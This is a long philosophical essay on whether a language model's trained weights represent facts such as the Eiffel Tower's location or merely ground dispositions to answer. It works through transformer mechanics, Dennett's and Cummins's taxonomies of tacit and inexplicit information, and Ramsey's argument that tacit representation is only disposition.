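# Do network weights represent knowledge or only ground dispositions?

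## What changes in a network when it learns a fact?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good model ranks "Paris" as the most probable next word. It does so because of its connection weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Most current models have billions of these weights, which stay fixed after training. Yet nobody can point to a sentence or symbol in the weights that means that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

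Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a network's weights represent knowledge. Some say the weights tacitly represent what the network knows. On this view, the content belongs to the network because of how it is built to behave, even though no separate item inside it has that content. Others, William Ramsey above all, say the weights only dispose the network to behave in certain ways. The dispute began over networks far smaller than today's, but it has become more pressing because engineers now routinely talk about facts being stored and edited in a model's parameters (the weights and other trained numbers).

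### From a prompt to "Paris"

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that virtually all modern language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Ministral-3-8B, a Mistral AI model with roughly eight billion weights, splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el" but leaves "Tower" whole. For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers, called a vector. These numbers are activations, the values that units take while the network processes a particular input, and the rest of the computation revises them.

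The revision happens in a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention adds to the vector at each position a mix of material from that position and earlier ones. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes every position separately through two or three large weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, an early and much-discussed attempt to find where such models keep facts, wrote the vector at position $i$ after block $l$ as

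$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. With the indices left out, the MLP layer's share comes in two steps:

$$x = \gamma(h + a), \qquad m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

Here $h$ is the vector from the previous block. The function $\gamma$ rescales the sum of $h$ and the vector that attention adds, the matrix $W_1$ multiplies the result, $\sigma$ suppresses negative values, and $W_2$ converts the output into a vector the block can add back to the running total. The entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are connection weights, which are the same for every prompt. Every $h$, $a$, $x$ or $m$ is an activation and depends on the prompt.

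In the example, attention makes the vector at "Tower" differ from the vector for any other tower by bringing in information from "E", "iff" and "el". The MLP layers then add to that vector, and some researchers interpret these layers as a memory that matches a key and returns a value. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), after the last block the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

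In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Ministral-3-8B the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors at every layer, as though each layer were the last. At the final "of", the early layers yield unrelated tokens such as "Nobody" and "Arias". The top token is "city" from layer 19. From layer 25 it is "Paris", which stays on top to the end except at one layer. The unrelated tokens may only mean that the scoring step, which the model normally uses on its last layer, doesn't fit the vectors in early layers. He and colleagues also found that more complex versions of the technique, which first fit a translation between layers on a body of text, can give different top tokens for the same vector when only that text changes.

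### What training leaves behind

Training uses the same computation plus a correction. The developer's program samples a passage, has the network predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. If the passage continues with "Paris" and the network gave "Paris" probability $p$, the usual penalty is $-\log p$, which is large when $p$ is small. The program then works out how the penalty would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it:

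$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta(-\log p)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the trained numbers and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous number of passages, few of which mention the Eiffel Tower. It never writes down a fact. It discards the activations it computes along the way, and the only lasting result is that the weights have somewhat different values.

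The weights do not change after training ends. A new prompt produces new activations, which last only for that prompt or conversation. A model that nobody is running has no activations, only a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file gets a model that also answers "Paris".

Two tasks in *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) show what the weights must contribute. In one, the researchers asked the model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent Kenya is in. The prompt gives the country and the relation but not the continent, so "Africa" has to come from what training did to the model. In the other, they put made-up records in the prompt (Kenya has marker "dax", China has marker "fep") and asked for the first or the second marker. Here the answer is in the prompt, and changing the records would not change the weights.

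Researchers can also change activations and weights separately. Wei and colleagues changed one activation vector at the end of a question, without changing any weights, and let the remaining blocks compute from the altered vector. Meng and colleagues, working with the older model GPT-2 XL, restored selected activations in one set of experiments and altered an MLP matrix in another. Changing an activation affects a single run, while changing a matrix affects every later run that uses it.

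Weights usually stay constant while a network is in use, but "fast weights" are an exception. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews networks in which these weights change as the input comes in and act as a short-term memory, while a second network with ordinary trained weights controls the changes. Fast weights are therefore temporary, much like activations. The dispute about stored knowledge concerns the slow, trained weights.

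### Dispositions and what grounds them

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) calls the striking the circumstance, the shattering the manifestation, and the properties of the glass that bring about the shattering the causal basis of its fragility. A trained network has dispositions too. It may be disposed to answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, even if it has never received a prompt about the tower.

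The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses counterexamples to the obvious definition, that a thing is disposed to shatter when struck if and only if it would shatter if struck. The simplest is a glass wrapped in packing material, which wouldn't break if struck but which most people would still call fragile. Some philosophers reply that the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break when struck without the packing. The same choice comes up with language models. If an instruction earlier in the prompt requires replies to contain only digits, the model may never produce "Paris". Whether it is still disposed to do so depends on which conditions count as relevant.

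The categorical basis of a disposition is the standing structure that gives a thing that disposition. (Many philosophers prefer McKitrick's term, "causal basis", because it leaves open whether the structure is itself dispositional, but the difference hardly matters for a matrix of fixed numbers.) Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, in a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe the basis as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, if the disposition is probabilistic, for the relevant chance of it. The probabilistic clause suits language models well, since the weights and prompt together determine the probability of "Paris" and a random draw may then determine whether the model outputs it. The weights also depend on the architecture, because the same numbers in a differently wired network would do nothing useful.

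Prior and her co-authors also hold that a disposition is distinct from its basis. On their view, being fragile means having some property or other that plays the right causal role, so two models with quite different weights can share the disposition to answer "Paris". Others, such as David Armstrong, identify the disposition with its basis. On either view, both sides of the dispute about weights can accept that weights ground dispositions, but they disagree about whether weights also represent knowledge.

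### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

The "more" would be representation. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Egan distinguishes the vehicle, the physical state or structure that does the representing, from the content, which is how the vehicle represents things as being. On a paper map of Paris, the ink is the vehicle, and part of the content is that the Eiffel Tower stands on the left bank of the Seine.

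A representation with content is accurate only under certain conditions, so it can be inaccurate. A map that puts the tower on the wrong bank of the river is inaccurate even if nobody uses it. A torn or faded map is damaged, but it may still be accurate. Egan holds that any theory of mental content must allow for misrepresentation. An internal state that represents cats must be able to misfire, for instance when a large rat triggers it on a dark night, and still count as representing a cat.

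She also doubts that facts about causes, evolutionary functions or resemblance ever settle on their own what a state represents. In her view the vehicles are real, but theorists choose among possible contents partly according to what they want to explain. Mace and Roskies call this combination "uneasy bedfellows" in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. The claim that weights represent a given fact could therefore fail in at least two ways. No state might qualify as the vehicle for that fact, or a state might qualify without anything to settle what it is about.

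### A database entry, a bent spring and a weight matrix

A database might have a row that reads "Eiffel Tower, location, Paris". The row stays there between queries, and a program that looks it up will print "Paris". A car's suspension spring can also keep a permanent sag after the car has carried far too heavy a load. The sag changes how the car takes every later bump, and a mechanic could estimate the old load from it, but hardly anyone would say that the spring represents the load.

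A trained weight matrix resembles both the spring and the database. Like the spring, it reached its present state through a long series of small adjustments. Like the database, it helps produce "Paris" when the question is about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" when it is about the Brandenburg Gate. Which of the three stores information about something, and why?

Persistence and influence on later behaviour can't be the reason, because all three have both. An observer's ability to work backwards to the cause isn't enough either, since the mechanic can do that with the spring. The database has a separate row for the fact. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) contrasts this with neural networks, where weights determine how the network processes an input, but generally no individual weight corresponds to one rule or fact. But requiring a separate token for representation would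 rule out tacit representation by definition, and its defenders would fairly object that this assumes what they deny.

Error looks like a more promising test, though it doesn't settle the matter either. A row that reads "Rome" is false whether or not anyone queries it, while a sagging spring can be defective but not false. When a model answers "Rome", the answer is plainly false, but it is much less clear whether anything in the weights was false before the prompt arrived. Ramsey requires a theory to show how a state functions as a representation and not merely as a cause, and Egan lists among his conditions that a theory must not count many plainly non-representational things as representations. An argument that counts the weight matrix as a representation is therefore flawed if it must also count the spring as one.

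Researchers commonly talk about where a model stores facts, and the answer affects how to interpret this. Meng and colleagues opened their paper by asking "Where does a large language model store its facts?", and Wei and colleagues still describe earlier research as having investigated where parameters store knowledge. If weights represent facts, that is a literal question with a possible answer. If they only ground dispositions, one can still ask which weights matter for which responses, but the answer won't be the location of a fact. Measurements don't automatically decide between the two views. For example, *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a "parametric knowledge score", which compares the next-token probabilities one would read off the activations before and after an MLP layer. Both sides can accept this score, which shows how much the layer's weights changed the reading.

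The phrase "editing what the model knows" has the same ambiguity. Suppose an engineer alters some weights so that the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the weights held a representation of the tower's location, the engineer has changed its content, and answers that relied on the old location, such as advice on which airport to fly to, ought to change too. If there were only dispositions, the engineer has changed how the model tends to respond, and it would be less surprising if some answers changed and others didn't. A company that promises to delete somebody's home address from a model is promising to remove an item on the first view, and to change what the model will output under some range of prompts on the second. Budding observes that the technical work on locating and editing facts has practical aims and gives limited thought to what it means to attribute knowledge to a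 model.

People often confuse the question of whether weights represent facts with two others. One is whether activations represent. A philosopher can hold that the activation pattern at "Tower" represents the Eiffel Tower while the model processes the prompt, but deny that the weights that helped produce the pattern represent anything. So the fact that researchers can read "Paris" off an activation is not yet evidence about the weights. The other question is whether language models are conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* counts as representations the "subpersonal" states that cognitive science posits, which are states in a person's perceptual or motor systems that the person need not be aware of. A paper map also represents a city without experiencing anything. We can therefore answer the question about weights either way without deciding whether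 the model has any experience.

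## What is tacit representation?

The database and the weight matrix can both produce "Paris", but only the database has a separate row for the fact. Daniel Dennett's terms for this kind of difference come from "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), which distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Three years later, Robert Cummins discussed one of Dennett's examples and was less willing to call it representation. Much of the later argument about connection weights, including William Ramsey's case against tacit representation, draws on both philosophers.

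### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation, which requires the system to contain a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in a place where it can affect what the system does. The object must have an interpretation, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it. The database row about the Eiffel Tower meets these conditions. Chandler adds that people who write such definitions generally want them to exclude connection weights. They feel that nobody can judge the information in weights true or false, and that the system can't reason from it.

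A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. If a database has one row that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that puts Paris in France, it implicitly represents that the tower is in France, even if no query ever derives this. By this definition, a system that stores a few axioms of arithmetic also implicitly represents theorems that no computer will ever have time to derive. Chandler doubts that implicit information explains anything a system does unless the system could derive it. If a network's weights contain no explicit facts, they can't contain implicit ones in this sense either, because there is nothing for them to follow from. The dispute about weights is therefore about tacit representation.

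Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. As Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, engineers laid out the calculator's circuits so that its outputs would conform to arithmetic, and it adds 2 and 2 without looking up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4. The calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and various interim results. Behind these, Dennett finds only a "dispositional competence" to give the right answers. By contrast, if a calculator worked from a stored table of sums, each entry in the table would be an explicit representation. In a language model, the prompt and the output correspond to the question and the answer, the activations to the interim results, and the weights to the circuits.

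Dennett admitted that he had given "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed at examples. Spitzer tries to be more precise, defining a tacit representation as whatever gives a system some disposition. Taken alone, this definition describes the categorical basis of any disposition, so the sag in the car's spring would qualify. She therefore adds two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that a representation must carry information about what it represents and must have the function of carrying it. She argues that the calculator's circuits meet both conditions, because they contain information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed them to. The sag presumably does not, since nobody designed it and no process selected it.

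The weak point is the phrase "information about how to". Spitzer uses "information" in an everyday sense, in which anyone who knows how to do a flip-turn while swimming has information about how to do one. In that sense, it's hard to see why a heart, which evolved to pump blood, doesn't contain information about how to pump blood. One could reply that a heart has no know-how, but that excludes the heart by appealing to know-how rather than to Dretske's conditions.

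Function is more helpful in deciding what a tacit representation is about. A cheap calculator may return 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3, so what it computes differs slightly from arithmetic, and we need a reason to say that it tacitly represents arithmetic rather than what it actually computes. Chandler discusses the same problem for a small network, described by Paul Smolensky, that follows Ohm's law for electrical circuits, perhaps only approximately. He answers that the network's function is to give outputs that agree with the law, so a departure from the law is an error. Function also gives him a reason to deny that planets tacitly represent Kepler's laws, since their motion fits the laws but has no function.

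### Why explicit representations need know-how

Dennett also argues that not everything a system knows how to do can be explicit. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, restates the argument with chess. Suppose a player finds a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to work out which moves are legal on the pictured board, which is more or less the original problem. An explicit rule about how knights move doesn't solve it either, because something has to find the rule, recognise that it applies and apply it. If that takes another explicit rule, the same problem arises for the new rule, and so on without end. Players do manage to move, so at some point a system must work in the right way without consulting a picture or a rule.

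Gilbert Ryle had used a similar regress earlier, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he summed it up by saying that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. Even the strongest defenders of explicit representation accept the point. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head, but as Steiner (2005) notes in *Mental Explicitness*, they required only the objects of computation to be explicit. Some of the rules must be hardwired, because otherwise the system would never act.

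So the regress shows that explicit representations are useless without some machinery that isn't itself explicit. It doesn't show that this machinery is a second kind of representation, and Fodor could accept the whole argument while describing the machinery as hardwired processes that operate on representations. The argument also doesn't show that any particular fact is tacit. Database software needs a mechanism for reading rows, and that mechanism can't consist entirely of more rows, but the location of the Eiffel Tower is still stored explicitly in a row. The claim that a language model tacitly represents the tower's location therefore needs a further argument.

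The DeepMind researcher makes the more modest claim that a collection of circuits might produce the right answer about a fact with no separate "feature" for it. Interpretability researchers often break a model's activations down into features, which are directions that each seem to stand for something, such as dogs or Arabic text. Models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature, and some researchers take this as a sign that many more features remain to be found. The DeepMind researcher replies that this follows only if a model has to represent everything it knows explicitly.

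This shows that tacit facts are possible, not that any model has them. The post's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess-playing system that may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. Some variable presumably records the chosen move, but the reasons may not be explicit anywhere. The author would be fairly surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights, so the example doesn't carry over directly.

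### The queen that came out early

Dennett's other example comes from his earlier book *Brainstorms*. The designer of a chess program told him what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many levels of explicit representation, but according to Dennett none of them contained anything like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

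Dennett regards the designer's description as legitimate. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, we adopt the "intentional stance" toward a system when we explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires. Such explanations can be true and indispensable even if the system has no inner item for each belief they mention. So the lack of a sentence about the queen is no reason to deny that the program thinks it should bring its queen out.

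Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks how the information that the queen should come out early could be in a chess system when nothing in the system has that content. He calls this "inexplicit information" and allows that it may be false. He sets aside one dull explanation, that the system constructs such a goal when it runs, even though the program's text doesn't mention early queen moves. For instance, a rule could tell the system to deploy whichever piece currently has the highest rating, and early in the game that might regularly be the queen. The running system would then have an explicit goal of deploying the queen, and Cummins assumes that this never happens.

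### Capacitors, directions and side effects

Some information is implicit in the point a program has reached. Cummins imagines a circuit-testing system that checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction about capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, because it couldn't have got there otherwise, and its memory need not contain any record of this. Cummins calls this information control-implicit and says programmers rely on it constantly.

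Early queen moves could come about in a similar way. Suppose a programmer tries to prevent them by having the program consider the lowest-rated pieces first and move on to higher-rated ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Suppose the program also scores moves partly by how aggressive they are, which makes sense later in the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects most of them and soon gets to the queen. In effect, it assumes far too early that only a queen move is acceptable.

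Chandler thinks the program in Dennett's story wants to get its queen out, which he finds more natural than saying it believes the queen should come out. He reads Cummins's example as a program designed to bring the queen out. But the programmer in that example ordered the pieces to keep the queen from coming out early, and its early appearance is a side effect. If desires are based on functions, as they are in Chandler's theory, this program should have no desire to bring its queen out.

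Other information, which Cummins calls domain-implicit, depends on the surroundings. His example is a set of directions to his house that only count turnings, intersections and houses. The directions don't state where he lives, and a visitor can't deduce it from them and the starting point. Given a second set of directions to Paul's house, the visitor could only find out whether Paul and Cummins live in the same place by following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map. Yet if the directions lead to the bus depot, the visitor can fairly complain that Cummins gave the wrong information. The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early could be domain-implicit if the program played weak tactics for controlling the centre and good opponents regularly exploited them to draw out the queen. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment would then really be the opponent's goal.

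### Representing a rule and executing it

Cummins's remaining type is information in the rules a system executes. He introduces it with FIXIT, an imaginary program that diagnoses faulty appliances. A novice may believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infer that the plug needs checking. An expert follows a rule: if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in. The expert is faster and makes different kinds of mistakes, because the novice has to work out what to do.

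FIXIT could have the expert's rule in two ways. The rule might be an item in its memory, in which case Cummins is willing to say that FIXIT knows it, or it might be an instruction in the program that FIXIT runs. To illustrate the second way, Cummins imagines a chess program with the instruction "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". The programmer presumably believed this was good advice, and the program behaves as if it believed so too. But the program only executes the rule, and Cummins says it represents the rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled then stretch". Executing the rule amounts to having a disposition to bring the queen out early.

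For Cummins, knowledge and belief require a representation that exists in the running system, is available as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed against evidence. He doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient. The chess program's representations, such as those of where the pieces stand, meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third if the program can learn. The instruction about the queen meets none of them.

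Cummins argues that the program text, even if it is stored somewhere in the computer, perhaps on a disk, is data for the interpreter, the separate software that reads the program and carries it out. If engineers built the chess program directly into circuits, there would be no text and the system would play the same way. One could also object that the program has procedural knowledge, or know-how, because it executes the rule. Cummins notes that people usually accept this way of talking about cognitive systems, though nobody says that rubber bands know how to stretch. He would keep "procedural knowledge" for rules that a system has in memory.

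Cummins therefore agrees with Dennett that it is common and useful to describe a system by contents it doesn't explicitly represent. He even thinks the rules a system executes are the basic explanation in cognitive science, since without them nothing the system knows could affect what it does. But he denies that this information amounts to knowledge or belief, explicitly including tacit knowledge and belief.

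The disagreement is about more than words, because a player who believed that the queen should come out early could use that belief to plan the queen's path, and might drop the belief after losing a few queens. The chess program that merely executes the rule can do neither. Dennett could respond that someone taking the intentional stance would soon notice this, because predictions based on the belief would start to fail. That seems right, but it suggests that "it thinks it should get its queen out early" describes the program well only in a narrow range of situations.

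Dennett's position also doesn't apply directly to weights. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, distinguishes between attributing content to a whole person and attributing it to a part, such as a neural structure. A pianist who can play "Moon River" may know a proposition about how to play it that she can't put into words. The claim that some part of her contains instructions for playing it is a different theory. Similarly, the designer's remark about the queen concerned the whole program, whereas "the weights represent that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" concerns a part of a model. One could accept on Dennett's grounds that the model knows where the tower is and still deny that its weights represent this. Spitzer attributes tacit representation to both the calculator and its circuitry, but the claim about the circuitry needs its own argument.

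### What kind of information is in a weight matrix?

The notion of control-implicit information does not fit facts in weights well. The information about the power supply is present in the fault-finder only at a certain stage of a run, while a model's disposition to answer "Paris" lasts as long as its weights do. Control flow also varies much less in a transformer than in Cummins's programs. Every prompt passes through the same blocks in the same order, although some models send different tokens to different sets of weights.

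The directions to Cummins's house are a somewhat closer analogy to a model's weights. Nobody can tell where the directions lead without following them, and researchers usually can't tell what a model will answer without running it. The token "Paris" is also connected with a city only through how people use the word outside the model. But the directions need real or mapped streets to pick out any location, while a model on a laptop with no internet connection will still output "Paris". Whatever makes it output "Paris" rather than "Rome" must therefore come from the weights and the prompt.

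Weights most resemble rules that a system executes. The computer multiplies activations by the weights to produce an answer, and the network doesn't look the weights up and reason from them. Cummins's point about the interpreter also applies, since the software that runs the network, rather than the network itself, reads the file of weights. His chess program constructs a representation of the board by executing instructions that it doesn't represent. By the same reasoning, a model's weights would hold inexplicit information, and only its activations would be candidates for knowledge or belief.

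The comparison has limits, mostly because no programmer wrote the model's rules. The chess program has a listing that shows exactly which instructions it executes. For GPT-2 XL and Ministral-3-8B, programmers wrote instructions for operations such as matrix multiplication, but none about the Eiffel Tower, and the same instructions would run a model that answered "Rome". "If asked where the Eiffel Tower is, answer Paris" is a description someone gave later of what the weights do with certain inputs. Many other descriptions fit the same weights, and there is no listing to check them against.

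Function might settle the matter, as it does for Chandler's network. Spitzer borrows an account from Dretske on which functions can come from learning as well as from design or natural selection, and she counts neural networks among the systems that can represent tacitly. But training selected the weights by penalising the network for predicting text badly, so their function may only be to continue passages as their writers did. The weights would then carry information about which words tend to follow which. If a model were given the opening of a comic novel in which thieves move the tower to Rome, and continued with "Rome", it would be working perfectly. A defender of tacit facts can reply that predicting ordinary text about the tower well requires getting its location right. That is plausible, but getting the location right would then be a means to fulfilling the weights' function, not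 the function itself.

Cummins's division between instructions and data also fails for trained networks. In his chess program, the instructions determine what to do and the data record the current state, such as where the pieces are. In a trained network, the same weights contribute to both its grammar and its answer about the Eiffel Tower. So a fact that Cummins would expect to find in the data is in what otherwise looks like the program.

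His marks of belief are harder to apply. Training corrects the weights, which looks a little like openness to evidence, but the training program makes these corrections without assessing whether any claim is true. If a user gives the trained model a news report that the tower has moved to Rome, the model may answer "Rome" for the rest of the conversation while every weight stays the same. Another mark is availability as a premise. A model that correctly says which country the tower is in may have used "Paris" as an intermediate step. If so, the premise was an activation, and Cummins could accept that without granting that the weights know anything.

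## Why does Ramsey hold that tacit representation is only disposition?

William Ramsey holds that a structure that only disposes a system to behave in a certain way doesn't represent anything, and that people who call it a tacit representation have confused dispositions with representations. He goes further than Cummins, who allowed that a chess program can have inexplicit information about when to move its queen but objected to calling it knowledge. Ramsey's main target was connectionism, which tries to explain thinking with networks of simple units and weighted connections, so his argument applies directly to weights.

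Ramsey (2007) traces his doubts about representation in networks to the mid-1980s, when he was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, and connectionist research was taking off there. He kept asking how a network's nodes or connections functioned as representations, and people often shrugged and asked what else these parts could be doing. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey answers that they could be passing on causal influence or grounding dispositions.

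### The job description challenge

The book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares representations to pumps. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in an organism is a pump but, when colleagues ask how it works as one, can only say that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so this structure sounds more like a sponge. The biologist may be right about everything the structure does and still be wrong to call it a pump. Ramsey similarly asks anyone who claims to have found an inner representation to explain what it does that makes it a representation rather than some other cause of behaviour. He calls this the job description challenge.

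To meet the challenge, a state must have content that is "in some way pertinent to how it is used". Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, separates three conditions. The state must be able to have content of its own, unlike a road sign, which has content only because people interpret it. It must interact causally with other states. And its content must be relevant either to how the system works or to our best explanation of how it works. Sprevak thinks Ramsey's argument depends mostly on the relevance condition. It is also the vaguest, and Ramsey deliberately leaves open what "relevant" means. On many theories, content depends on a state's history or on distant objects, and it's hard to see how either could affect what happens inside the system now.

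Ramsey uses a compass to separate this challenge from the better-known problem of where content comes from. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. It functions as a representation because people consult it to find their way. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that anyone uses the needle this way. Similarly, a theory that explained why certain weights are about the Eiffel Tower rather than the Arc de Triomphe would still have to explain how they function as representations. The compass has a human reader, but a theory of thinking that put a reader inside the system would have to explain how that reader thinks. So Ramsey wants a job that a mechanism can do and that we would still recognise as representing.

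For Ramsey, whether part of a system is a representation depends on whether we explain more by treating it as one. Being able to describe a system in representational terms isn't enough, because we can describe any object that way, even a rock, which we could say believes it should stay still. Nor can we rule out representation just because a purely physical description is possible, since in principle we could give one of any system, even a computer full of symbols. Ramsey admits that applying his test takes judgement and relies on our ordinary concept of representation, which he doubts has a strict definition.

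Scientists should care about the ordinary concept of representation because without it they can apply the word to things that represent nothing. The psychologist Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes. By that definition a trained network's weights represent, but so does the sagging suspension spring. Ramsey imagines a "representational theory of diseases" whose author calls viruses and bacteria "representations." The viruses and bacteria would explain the illnesses well, but not by representing anything.

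### From the firing pin to the vase

Before turning to tacit representation, Ramsey criticises what he calls the receptor notion, which is common in neuroscience. On this notion, a state represents a condition if it responds reliably to it. For example, researchers often say that a cell in the visual system represents an edge because it fires when an edge is in view. But many things respond reliably to their causes without representing them, so Fred Dretske added that the state must have become part of the system because it responds in that way.

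Ramsey's counterexample is the firing pin of a gun. The pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the round, and gun designers include it because it does this. It meets Dretske's condition, yet hardly anyone would say that it represents the trigger. We can explain everything the pin does by describing how it connects the trigger to the round.

Weights aren't receptors, since a prompt changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, the book's fifth chapter, covers cases like theirs, in which people closely link a system's dispositions with information that it supposedly represents "inexplicitly". Grush (2008), in *Representation Reconsidered*, a review with the same title as the book, describes the parallel neatly. The receptor notion finds representation in things that other things reliably cause, and the tacit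 notion finds it in things that reliably cause others. With the help of Grush's summary, we can set out the argument in numbered premises:

1. People say that a network tacitly represents something because its structure reliably causes the right behaviour.
2. Many physical structures reliably cause some kind of behaviour, and so ground dispositions, without representing anything.
3. We lose nothing from our explanation of what the network does if we say "disposition" instead of "representation".
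4. A structure earns the name "representation" only if its content helps to explain what the system does.

If all four premises are true, the structure of the network shouldn't be called a representation. According to Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, Ramsey's examples for premise 2 include a vase, which would have to represent that it breaks when hit hard enough, and a copy machine, which would have to know how to collate paper. Cummins uses a rubber band to make the same point.

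Ramsey also worries that the theory that minds use representations would become trivial if any architecture that causes good performance counted as representing the system's know-how. Even a purely mechanical theory of thinking, which proposed no representations, would then turn out to be representational. Ramsey thinks "the mind uses representations" should be an interesting claim that could prove false. The same goes for "the weights represent what the model knows". If this is true of every model that answers well, whatever researchers find inside it, the claim adds nothing to what we already knew from the model's answers.

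Ramsey concludes only that connectionist theories misdescribe an important part of the system, not that they are false.

### Does the argument also get rid of symbols?

Not everyone who believes in tacit representation would accept premise 1. Spitzer and Chandler both require the structure to have a suitable function, which a vase's fragility lacks. Ramsey can reply that the firing pin and the copy machine have functions too. But the copy machine handles the pages it collates, while a language model answers questions about a tower it has no contact with. Giving true answers about something absent is more like representing than collating paper is, and the firing pin example doesn't show that having this function is insufficient for representation.

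Premise 1 also concerns only one reason for saying that weights represent. Ramsey accepts that some inner states represent because their structure mirrors the structure of what they are about, and someone who thinks weights represent might appeal to that instead. So even if the argument works, it shows only that a model's disposition to answer correctly is not by itself a good reason to think that its weights represent.

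Premise 2 is plainly true, but it doesn't show that whatever grounds a disposition can't also represent. The database row about the Eiffel Tower grounds the software's disposition to print "Paris", and it still represents where the tower is. A street map disposes people who carry it to turn left at certain corners, and it still represents the streets. Anything that represents and has effects will ground some dispositions, so Ramsey needs premise 3 to get from "dispositional" to "merely dispositional".

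In a footnote to *Representations gone mental* (2013), Morgan turns this into an objection. He thinks Ramsey's argument depends on a misleading picture of explicit symbols, in which each one sits in the machine like a word on a page. A classical computer, which works by manipulating symbols, may scatter the pieces of a single symbol across its memory. Which symbol the pieces form then depends on how the processor reads them, and therefore on the dispositions they ground in the rest of the machine. If being able to describe a state by its dispositions were enough reason to eliminate it as a representation, we would have to eliminate these symbols as well.

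This objection seems to show that a representation need not be in one place, so we can't dismiss weights just because a fact is spread over many of them. But it doesn't show that a network uses its weights the way a processor uses the scattered symbol, which matters more. The processor fetches the symbol and uses it as an item, whereas a network doesn't look up its weights, just as Cummins's chess program doesn't look up its rule about the queen.

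Ramsey can also say what we would lose by describing a classical computer without content. Suppose it multiplies 23 by 57 through a series of additions, passing each result to the next step. To see one of its components as an adder, we have to treat its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers. Otherwise we see only one physical state leading to another and can't explain how the component helps to reach 1311. Ramsey calls these inputs and outputs input-output representations, although Tonneau notes that Ramsey later questions whether they play a representational role.

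A language model's interim results are its activations, so this argument, if it works, supports the view that activations have content. The weights are more like the adder, which adds whether or not we say it represents addition. Premise 3 looks most plausible for components like this.

### Critics who leave the verdict on tacit representation alone

Ramsey concludes more broadly that if connectionism is the right theory of the mind, the mind mostly works without representations, and beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist. Many of his critics have attacked this conclusion, and their objections are easy to mistake for defences of tacit representation.

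Grush objects that Ramsey conflates two ways of classifying theories: by the kind of system they propose, such as a classical computer or a connectionist network, and by the kind of representation they rely on. Ramsey discusses tacit representation mostly in connection with networks, but Grush points out that Ramsey's chapter also finds it in classical systems. Non-classical systems can also contain inner models of the kind that Ramsey accepts as representations. Grush's examples come from control theory, where part of a system predicts what will happen by simulating it. A network may therefore contain representations that meet Ramsey's standards even if he is entirely right about tacit representation. But this objection doesn't show that tacit representation is more than disposition. If a classical program also has structures that only ground dispositions, as Cummins's chess program seems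 to, Ramsey's argument applies to those as well.

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, whom Morgan cites among those who have made a similar case, give two independent replies. First, they argue that connectionist models, like classical ones, can rely on a match between the structure of an inner state and the structure of what it represents. Second, they argue that classical theories also fail Ramsey's challenge to show that something inside the agent plays a representational role, insofar as the representations he accepts in those theories refer to a cognitive agent. The first reply would support the view that weights represent if somebody could find such a match in them. The second removes an advantage of classical computers but doesn't show that networks represent anything.

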